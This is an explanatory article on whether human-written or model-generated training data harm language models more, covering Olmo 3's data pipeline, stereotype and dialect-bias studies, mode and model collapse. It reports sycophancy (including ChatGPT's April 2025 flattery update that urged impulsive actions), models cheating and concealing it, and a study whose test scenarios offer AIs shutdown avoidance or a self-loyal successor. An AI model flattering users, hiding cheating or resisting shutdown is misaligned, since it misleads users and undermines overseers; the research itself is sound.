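# Harms from human-generated and synthetic training data in AI systems

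## Where training data come from and what counts as harm

Training data are the examples from which an AI model learns. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the examples are mostly text, including web pages, scientific papers, computer code and sample conversations. People wrote nearly all the text in the earliest training sets, but developers now also train on text that other models generated. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe how this practice went from a niche technique to a central part of model training.

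Both human-generated and synthetic data can damage a model trained on them. Human writing contains prejudice, errors and abuse. Model output often reproduces the faults of the model that generated it, and it tends to under-represent whatever is unusual. Researchers disagree about which source does more harm, partly because they are considering different harms or different stages of model development.

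### The stages of training

Most developers publish little about their data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, is an exception. It released the training data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of Olmo 3, a family of language models. Ai2 promised "full traceability back to training data" in its announcement, *Olmo 3* (November 20, 2025). The technical report, also titled *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), sets out the recipe step by step. University researchers have used this kind of openness to trace an Olmo model's social reasoning largely to writing rich in dialogue, as Ai2 describes in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*. Ai2's newer open family, which it presented in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026), consists only of base models that have not gone through the later training stages, so Olmo 3 remains the fuller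 example.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, style and how often one thing appears with another. The procedure does not distinguish true statements from false ones, or fair descriptions from insults.

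Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. Web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web, made up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. Models helped to prepare this apparently human-written text. One transcribed the PDFs into plain text, and another, Google's Gemma 3, flagged PDFs that contained private information. A small classifier scored every web page for quality, having been trained on examples of good text that included explanations by Reddit users and three collections consisting largely of chatbot answers. The team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times, so a page's chance of being kept or repeated depended in part on how much it resembled a chatbot's answer. The crawl also runs to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT,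 so an unknown share of its pages must be unlabelled model output.

Other developers put synthetic text into pretraining on purpose. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing, in which a model rewrites a human-written document while keeping its information.

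After pretraining comes midtraining, a short continuation on more carefully chosen material. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens, and here the balance shifts: sources that the team labels synthetic supply about 57.5 billion of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions. A Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 7,500 problems in a standard mathematics collection, the team generated 100 similar ones. (A further stage, which accustoms the model to long documents, draws on much the same pools.)

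Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by training it, still through next-token prediction, on prompts paired with answers worth copying. People used to write both the prompts and the answers. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Natural Instructions, a dataset of 193,000 examples from 61 tasks, all produced by people. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million prompts with answers written by other models, chiefly the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Some of the prompts came from real users, including about 83,000 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with a chatbot.

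When one model generates answers and another trains on them, researchers call the first the teacher and the second the student. A student can learn more than skills from its teacher's answers. Ettinger and colleagues removed answers that mentioned other AI developers, and answers with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values" in the reasoning.

Next the developer trains the model on preferences. Preference data are judgements of which of several answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable relative to answers like the rejected one. In the classic form of the method, people compare the answers. For Olmo 3's reasoning version, the team instead had a large Qwen model and a very small one each answer 200,000 prompts, and counted the large model's answer as the better one without any human comparison. For the version without written-out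 reasoning, the team added pairs that a GPT model had judged. Both methods favoured longer answers. In one out of five GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was more than 538 tokens longer. The team capped the difference at 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data. Staff also tried out candidate versions in what they call "vibe tests" and let their impressions guide their choice, but did not use those impressions as training data.

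In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a prompt, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts. A program checks mathematics answers against a reference answer and checks code by running tests, many of them written by models. General conversation prompts, about a fifth of the total, have no such check, and another Qwen model scores the answers from 0 to 1.

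### Human, synthetic and mixed data

Human-generated data are text, images, labels or ratings that people produced without a generative model. Synthetic data are training data that a model wrote, rewrote, labelled or scored. Mixed data contain contributions from both people and models, either across a training set or within a single document. Examples of mixed documents include a model-written comprehension quiz about a Wikipedia passage and a model's transcription of a scientific paper.

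Text labeled "synthetic" is written by a model, but the information in it may come from people. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus on which its developers trained language models from start to finish without any ordinary web text. Models generated the whole corpus from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, so the volunteers who wrote those articles supplied the facts and chose which subjects to cover. Sorting such cases requires provenance, a record of a document's source and of every later change to it.

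Synthetic data also differ in whether they were verified, meaning that a program, a person or another model checked the generated examples before they were used for training. For one of its midtraining sets, the Olmo team generated puzzles whose answers a short Python program can confirm, and discarded every solution that failed. This kind of test doesn't work for open-ended writing, such as an essay on friendship.

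A bias is a systematic skew in a model's outputs, such as a stereotype or a preference for agreeable answers. Bias amplification occurs when a model learns a skew from its training data and strengthens it. For example, if 70% of the nurses in a set of training stories are women, the model might write stories in which 90% are.

Contamination is training data that the developer does not want the model to learn from, whether biased human content or unnoticed model output. Ettinger and colleagues, like many engineers, use the word more narrowly to mean test questions that have leaked into the training data and inflate the model's scores.

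In a feedback loop, a model's outputs become training data for that model or a later one. Some developers build the loop deliberately. They generate text with a model, filter it, train a new model on what remains, and use the new model to generate the next batch. The loop can also form by accident when people publish model output on the web and the next crawl collects it.

Model collapse is the degradation of models over generations of training on model-generated data, though papers define it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. The usual account starts with the tail of a distribution, which contains rare cases such as uncommon facts, dialects and styles. Something that occurs once in ten thousand documents may not occur at all in ten thousand generated ones, and a model trained only on those cannot learn it.

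### Four kinds of harm

Unfair treatment of groups covers stereotypes, the near-absence of some people from a model's output, and worse service, such as when a model answers questions less well in one dialect than in another. To assess it, an evaluator has to make the same request on behalf of different groups and compare the responses.

Loss of rare knowledge and variety is a separate harm from bias and factual error. A model could treat every group alike and make no false statements, yet still have lost the idioms of a small language or give a thousand students the same essay. Average benchmark scores measure this loss poorly because a test made of ordinary questions contains few rare ones.

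Some false content comes from people, who publish mistakes and lies. Models also make up facts, which researchers call hallucination, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that invented facts in synthetic data can spread to the models that learn from them. They also cite work in which student models matched a teacher model's style but were less accurate. This is a problem because a fluent style makes casual readers trust an answer.

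The remaining kind of harm is unwanted behaviour, which concerns how a model acts more than what it knows. A sycophantic model flatters users by agreeing with them when they are wrong. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by cheating on a task and concealing it. The long-windedness that the Olmo team had to filter out of its preference data is a mild example of unwanted behaviour.

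Reducing one harm can worsen another. A developer who uses a model to generate training text can raise the "temperature", a setting that makes improbable words more likely. The output becomes more varied but, as van Duijn and colleagues note, less correct. Whether this improves the data depends on which harm one counts, lost variety or false statements.

### Which harm, at what stage, compared with what

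The question "which does more harm, human or synthetic data?" therefore has no answer as it stands. Naming the harm is only the beginning.

The stage matters because a token late in training can affect a model far more than an early one. Synthetic sources in midtraining made up roughly 1% of all the tokens Olmo 3 had processed by the end of that stage. But they formed the majority of the midtraining data, and over that stage the smaller model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The same kind of text can also hurt at one stage and help at another. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their reasoning model further on answers from the large Qwen model, it got worse. When they instead used preference pairs that contrasted Qwen's answers with much weaker answers, the Olmo model improved.

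Whether synthetic data counts as harmful also depends on the alternative, because a developer who removes it must replace it or train on less data. The Olmo team evaluated candidate datasets for midtraining by mixing each with web pages and comparing the result with training on web pages alone. In that comparison, the Reddit quizzes, which a model wrote, added 3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The result doesn't show how they would compare with quizzes written by people, which hardly exist in such quantity.

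*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares real and synthetic text at one stage of training, the midtraining of a model called Steerling-8B. Separate runs used real web text, question-and-answer rephrasings of the same documents, and a mixture of the two, with 10 billion tokens each. Their average scores over six benchmarks were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, respectively. The developers kept the real text, which did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics. However, the benchmarks measure ability, so two models could score the same and still differ in their stereotypes or how readily they flatter users. The experiment also covered only one round of training on rephrased text, so it doesn't show what happens after five generations.

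### Three positions

Some researchers believe that the worst faults of AI models come from people, because models learn from text and ratings that reflect human prejudices, errors and a preference for agreeable answers. Others believe that training on model outputs does more harm, because rare content disappears and models pick up hidden traits from the models that generated their data. A third group believes that the source of the data matters less than how developers select, check and mix it, and that careful use can avoid most of the harm from either source.

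## The case that human-generated data do more harm

The view that people are the main source of harm starts from the fact that training can reward models for reproducing human faults. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and preference training rewards it for giving answers people liked. If people wrote unfairly about a group or liked being flattered, a model does well at these tasks by reproducing the unfairness and the flattery. On this view, synthetic data mostly pass on problems that began in human data. A teacher model picks up a skew from human text and repeats it in its answers, and a student model trained on those answers learns it too. Deleting the synthetic data would therefore leave the original source in place.

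Human influence reaches a model through text about the world, through ratings of the model's answers, and through what people write about AI.

### How a word association becomes a stereotype

Suppose that in a model's training text, sentences about a nurse continue with "she" nine times as often as with "he". Training pushes the model towards giving "she" a probability of 90% in such sentences, because that minimizes its error over the whole text. The figure describes the text correctly, but it becomes a stereotype when the model applies it to a particular nurse whose gender the prompt doesn't specify, or when an employer uses the model to sort applications. The figure may also reflect writers' habits more than any fact about nurses.

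Those habits can be misleading. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, pointed out that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what they expect readers to assume. Counting only direct pairings would therefore suggest that nurses are mostly men. They studied word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Nurse" still ended up closer to "female" than to "male", because an embedding also picks up indirect links through other words.

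"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" (2016) mainly examines a word embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each of three million words and phrases as a vector of 300 numbers. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the one for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve analogies by arithmetic. The embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The occupations closest to "she" included nurse, receptionist and librarian, while those closest to "he" included philosopher, captain and architect. American crowd workers agreed that many of the embedding's analogies matched common gender stereotypes. Professional journalists had written much of the text, so the skew did not depend on abusive or careless sources.

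A year later Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested a wider range of associations. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to infer people's associations from how quickly they respond to pairs of words. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) explains that the adapted test replaces response times with the similarity between word vectors. It compares two sets of words, such as male and female names, and measures whether one set lies closer than the other to pleasant words ("health", "love") rather than unpleasant ones ("war", "death"). According to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were more strongly associated with science than their female counterparts. No raters or other models helped produce these associations, so the embedding studies are unusually clear evidence that a machine can learn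 a stereotype from human text alone.

Large language models go through further training that should suppress such associations. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does in 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study gave the models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race. One version of the test paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect that kept their meaning.

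The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". Psychologists have asked Americans to choose adjectives for African Americans since 1933, and the models' choices agreed most closely with the answers from that first survey. When asked about African Americans directly, the models mostly gave favourable answers, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable ones. The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In an invented trial where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for the standard variety. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for the standard variety.

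Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, which includes parodies of the dialect that mock its speakers. The web is full of open racism too, but developers recognise that kind and remove much of it, first by filtering the text and then by training on human feedback. Few people recognise prejudice against a dialect, so it passes through both steps. A comparison of GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had human feedback training, fits this account. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' direct descriptions rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the associations with the dialect barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. (The two models differ in other respects as well, so the comparison is suggestive.)

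### Stereotypes in recent models

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models do very well on the standard tests, which usually name a group and then ask a question about it. They do much worse when a test indicates the group indirectly or looks for patterns across many outputs.

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to supply the rest. An association counted if, say, Jewish characters worked in finance at least twice as often as characters in general and the difference was statistically significant. Then 247 people in Britain rated the associations for harm. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, alongside about 200 harmless ones, and larger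 models did no better than smaller ones. All 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, twelve linked Jewish characters with finance, and ten linked high income with being Jewish.

A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which came from ten developers. Le Jeune and colleagues think the likely common source is shared pretraining data and similar methods of later training. Developers train on one another's outputs, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3, so a stereotype could instead spread from model to model. But the differences between languages favour a human origin. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, and these followed regional lines. A stereotype about immigrants recurred across Western European languages, and a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in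 languages tied to developing countries. One model could have passed these on to another, but the first would have had to learn them from people who write in those languages.

The study compares a model's stories only with other stories by the same model, so it shows that the stereotypes exist but not whether they are stronger or weaker than in the training text.

Question-answering tests support the same conclusion. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaced group labels with cues that a panel of annotators had confirmed, such as "Person A prays namaz" in place of "the Muslim". Many questions gave too little information to answer, so the correct response was "unknown". With cues in place of labels, open-weight models (those anyone can download) gave stereotyped answers more than six times as often. The bias was worst for caste and mildest for gender, as one would expect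 if developers had trained away only the biases that American researchers have studied most. Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap between cues and labels, although *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning helps in some cases.

The evidence on dialect has become more mixed. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) sent two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, the same requests in standard English, African American English and Singlish, the English of Singapore. The models almost never refused requests in dialect, and their answers to these were slightly closer to the reference text from Wikipedia, although the researchers had expected dialect users to get worse service. The answers were also less guarded and more negative, especially on politics and religion.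 The models refused more often when users stated in standard English that they were Black. The study doesn't overturn the findings of Hofmann and colleagues, because it tested how models serve speakers, while they measured what a model infers about a speaker. It does show that unequal treatment can now favor dialect users as well as disadvantage them.

Some of the trouble with dialect begins before training. Haq and Saldías cite work by Deas and colleagues, who found African American Language in as little as 0.007% of the documents in one major dataset and no more than 0.18% in any. Automated filters for quality and toxicity had removed much of it. The filters reflect someone's idea of good English, but developers caused the shortage by how they selected text, not the people who wrote in the dialect.

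### Pretraining or fine-tuning

If stereotypes come from the mass of human text, a model's biases should depend more on its pretraining than on the smaller dataset that turns it into an assistant. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested a version of this prediction for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. For each of 32 biases, they gave a model a neutral prompt and a loaded one. The neutral prompt might ask what share of a budget to allocate, and the loaded one would first ask whether the share should exceed 74%. The bias score was the difference between the answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

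Researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose fine-tuned versions had shown different biases, and swapped the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned each base model on its own dataset and on the other's, three times each with different random settings. They then compared the models' scores across 32 biases. If the fine-tuning data were the source of the biases, models that shared a dataset should have similar scores, whatever their base.

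The base model affected the biases more than the fine-tuning data did. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models each way and scored the fit on a standard measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no structure. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. One of the datasets in that second comparison, ShareGPT, consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so fine-tuning on many model-written answers changed the biases less than the choice of base model did.

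This is good support for the claim that synthetic data mostly pass on existing biases, but it has limits. A score of 0.104 means the clusters are loose. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and training method as well as in text, so the differences attributed to pretraining may not come only from what people wrote. The models also showed almost none of the biases before fine-tuning. On one test of whether a believable conclusion distorts logical judgement, T5's score rose from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 after it. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency which fine-tuning then brings out. This is plausible, since fine-tuning on the same data brought out different tendencies in different models, but it means that fine-tuning was necessary for the harm to appear.

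### Ratings and flattery

People also shape a model by judging its answers. Developers often use raters' comparisons to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts which answer a rater would choose. The reward model then supplies the scores for reinforcement learning.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and raters compare an answer that warmly agrees with one that corrects the mistake. If raters choose the agreeable answer even slightly more often than they should, the reward model learns to give agreement a slightly higher score. Training then applies that small bonus over thousands of examples, and the assistant develops a habit of agreeing, even if no rater wanted it to flatter users.

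Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five leading assistants of the time tended to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In a dataset of human comparisons, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

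The problem then appeared in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, and the new version praised users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

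OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. In an earlier statement, which a user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in trials liked it, and OpenAI went ahead.

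This is the clearest case of human judgement harming a widely used product, and it can be explained without model-written text. However, the evidence is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. The company changed several things at once and has not published a comparison in which only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data differ. Its account is also consistent with the view that how data are selected matters more than whether they come from humans or models. OpenAI said thumbs data are often useful, and the harm came when it gave them too much weight.

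Ratings can also be biased against a dialect. Haq and Saldías cite *Rejected Dialects* (2025), in which Mire and colleagues found that reward models were about 4 percentage points less accurate on texts in African American Language and often scored them lower. When a developer uses such a reward model to score answers, the skew in the resulting synthetic data may come from the raters.

### Ratings and sameness

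A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. Researchers call this mode collapse, in which the model concentrates on its most probable answer, the mode, and rarely gives others that are just as good. It differs from model collapse, which develops over generations of training on model output.

Explanations used to focus on training algorithms. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters are a cause too. Psychologists have long known that people like what they have met before and tend to find easily read text more truthful. Raters with these tendencies will favour conventional answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and describe it with a simple formula:

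reward = usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model) + noise

The base model learned from an enormous amount of text, so the probability it assigns to an answer measures how conventional the answer is. The parameter α measures how much raters value convention for its own sake, and it is zero if they care only about usefulness.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, raters found the more conventional answer, meaning the one to which a base model assigned higher probability, more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Base models also assign high probability to clear, orderly writing, so part of the effect may reflect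 a real merit that the correctness rating missed.

Even a modest α can have a large effect. Preference training usually includes a penalty, with a strength called β, that stops the assistant from moving too far from the base model. The derivation in *Verbalized Sampling* shows that the best possible assistant under this scheme gives each answer a probability proportional to

(base model's probability)^γ × e^(usefulness/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

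When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the first affects their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 78%, 17% and 5%. The most likely joke now dominates, although it is no funnier than the others. A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this, because it would reproduce the raters' taste exactly.

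Later training hides the variety a model learned from human text, but a different prompt can bring much of it back. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers together with their probabilities, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with an ordinary request.

How much raters contribute to the sameness is uncertain, though some evidence implicates them. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found variety fell little during fine-tuning and sharply during preference training. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that in some families of models the largest drop comes during fine-tuning, and that some models are more varied than the human writing they should match.

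There are also explanations that compete with the raters' taste. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even spread over several options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. It attributes this to a fault in how models choose at random, which appears once developers train them to follow instructions. If that is right, the raters' taste would matter less. Another cause is repetition in the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Much of the data at that stage now comes from other models, so a cliché like this may come more from those models than from raters.

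Human comparisons are also becoming rarer, and the preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning version included none. Typicality bias could enter such data only indirectly, through a model shaped by earlier human ratings. Supporters of this view expect that to happen, but none of these studies measured it.

### What people write about AI

People have written many novels, films and research papers about machines that deceive their makers and refuse to be switched off. A model trained on this text and then instructed to act as an AI assistant might predict that an AI assistant behaves badly, and act accordingly. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

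Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the material about AI. Each model processed 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion in midtraining. There were four versions:

- The unfiltered model learned from the web text as it was.
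- For the filtered model, a list of blocked terms removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the team replaced by repeating other pages.
- A third model had the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems chose harmful actions. These made up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth had the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced similar choices and acted well.

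To measure misalignment, the team used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own. The misaligned choice always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The team generated synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions. It generated none for the other 1,503, which came from the textbook, so that these could test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

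| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The main evidence against human text is in the first two rows. Removing what people had written about AI from the training data cut misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Each question had only two options, so a model choosing at random would score about 50%. By that standard, the unfiltered model had no strong leaning towards bad behaviour. The filter removed friendly and neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile discussion, so the comparison shows that ordinary writing about AI, taken as a whole, made these models somewhat worse.

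All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs. The differences shrank but did not disappear. With a prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained with aligned documents did so 9% of the time. The model trained with misaligned documents had behaved worse than the unfiltered one before this later training, but behaved better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

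Adding aligned documents only late in the base model's training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The finished model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the documents appeared throughout training, and 15.2% of the time when they appeared only in the last 1%, which took about a tenth as much synthetic text. Adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

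The models are small by current standards, and the team trained each version only once. Choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The aligned documents closely resembled the test, and stories helped much less. One story collection rewrote old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the hero a loyal AI companion.

Six models generated all the documents added in this experiment, nearly 15 million of them. Adding the aligned documents helped far more than deleting human writing did, but the same models also wrote the misaligned ones, because the researchers asked for them. This fits badly with any simple rule that human data are harmful or that synthetic data are. Someone who thinks human data do more harm can fairly reply that people set the default, which was worse than it needed to be, and that synthetic text helped because people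 had specified its content. But that reply implies that the content of a document mattered more than who or what wrote it.

### Biases that people did not supply

The most direct objection comes from *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a commentary on other researchers' experiments. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) agree that models absorb human bias from text and that training on human preferences hides it without removing it. But they reject the ideas that models simply mirror people and that cleaner data would solve the problem.

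Several studies cited as evidence of harm from human-generated data found stronger biases in models than in the people the researchers compared them with, which could mean that models exaggerate the biases they learn. In the dialect study, for example, the models' associations were more negative than any recorded in surveys of Americans. But surveys record what people are willing to tell a psychologist, while models learn from what people post online, which may be much worse. A model can therefore show more bias than survey respondents while accurately reproducing the bias in its web data.

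Models can exaggerate a bias without worse data, though. In the nurse example, 90% of the sentences continued with "she", so a chatbot that always picks the most probable word will write "she" every time. Typicality bias has a similar effect, because it raises the share of whatever was already most common. In both cases the direction of the skew comes from people, and part of its size comes from the training or sampling method. Whether the skew grows further when models train on each other's outputs is a separate question. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also say that many biases are getting worse with each generation of models. *StereoTales* gives this only weak support. The more capable models it tested produced slightly more harmful associations, and model size made no detectable difference.

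Their other point, that some biases seem not to come from human data, is harder to reconcile with the human-data view. Models rate their own writing above that of other models even when people find the two equally good. They also favour text written by language models over text written by people, a preference they are unlikely to have learned from human authors. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2025), models that had to select among equally good candidates developed preferences between invented social groups. Nobody had ever written about these groups, so cleaning the human text could not have removed that bias in advance.

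## The case that model-generated data do more harm: losing rare content over generations

Researchers who think synthetic data do more harm point to the loss of rare content, which, unlike stereotypes and flattery, doesn't originate in what people wrote or preferred. Each time a model trains only on another model's output, some rare content drops out by chance, and the next model learns from what is left. New human writing may be as biased as the old, but people keep writing about obscure subjects and in minority dialects, whatever an earlier training set left out.

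On this view, faults in human-written text are also easier to repair. Text that usually calls a nurse "she" still contains sentences about male nurses, and a developer can find these and give them more weight. If a fact has dropped out of a synthetic corpus, filtering cannot bring it back, and the developer needs the original text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe the defects from model collapse as irreversible.

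### Why rare content disappears first

Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three sources of error. The main one is that every training set is finite. Suppose a word makes up one millionth of a text, and a model learns this frequency exactly, then generates a million words. The word appears once on average, but it has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If the next model simply learns the frequencies in that output, it gives the absent word a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can generate it again. A word that makes up 5% of the text appears about 50,000 times, give or take a few hundred, so it isn't at risk of disappearing this way.

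Some rare words become more common by luck, but words that vanish never return, so the vocabulary can only shrink. If the process runs long enough, only one word remains. A word that began as 5% of the text has a 5% chance of being the one left.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast this happens under replacement, a regime in which each generation trains only on the previous model's output. For a rare word in a large text, the probability of surviving k rounds is approximately

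1 − e^(−c × g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g(k))

Here c is the number of times the word occurred in the original text. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. Its survival depends on how many times it occurs, not on its share of the text, so chance alone does limited damage to a very large corpus. Even at a share of 0.007%, African American Language would appear in 70,000 of a billion documents. Sampling alone would not soon erase the dialect, but it would erase individual idioms, names and facts that occur only a few times.

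The second source of error is that a model may be too simple for its data. If the data form two separate clusters and the model can only represent one, it will centre that cluster in the gap between them, where there are hardly any real cases. The third is imperfect training. The procedure that adjusts a model's parameters can favour some patterns over others even when data are unlimited. The word-counting example has neither of these errors and still loses words. In a neural network all three occur together, and errors carry over from each generation to the next. More powerful models do not reliably fix this, because they can also reproduce the data's random quirks more closely.

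### A bell curve trained on its own output

A normal distribution, or bell curve, makes the process easy to follow in numbers. Two quantities describe it completely, the mean and the variance (the square of the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread). Replacement then works as follows:

1. Draw n values from the original curve.
2. Calculate their mean and variance. These two numbers are the model.
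3. Draw n new values from a bell curve with that mean and variance, discard the old values, and go back to step 2.

The average of n values misses the true mean by a random amount, typically about σ/√n. Each round adds another error of this kind, and nothing pulls the mean back towards its starting point because the original values are gone. Independent errors add up through their squares, so after t rounds the mean has wandered from its start with a standard deviation of

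σ × √(t/n)

The variance behaves less intuitively. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that is 1 on average, so one might expect it to stay roughly where it was. But a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original, and repeated multiplication keeps taking this small loss. The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n − 1), so a typical variance after t rounds is roughly

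σ² × e^(−t/(n − 1))

After 100 rounds of 100 values each, the mean has typically drifted by about σ, and the variance has fallen to about 0.36 of its original value. The tails shrink much more than the variance does. In the original curve, about one value in 370 lies more than 3σ from the centre. In the narrower curve, fewer than one in a million lies that far from its own centre. The share of values within σ of the centre has risen from 68% to about 90%.

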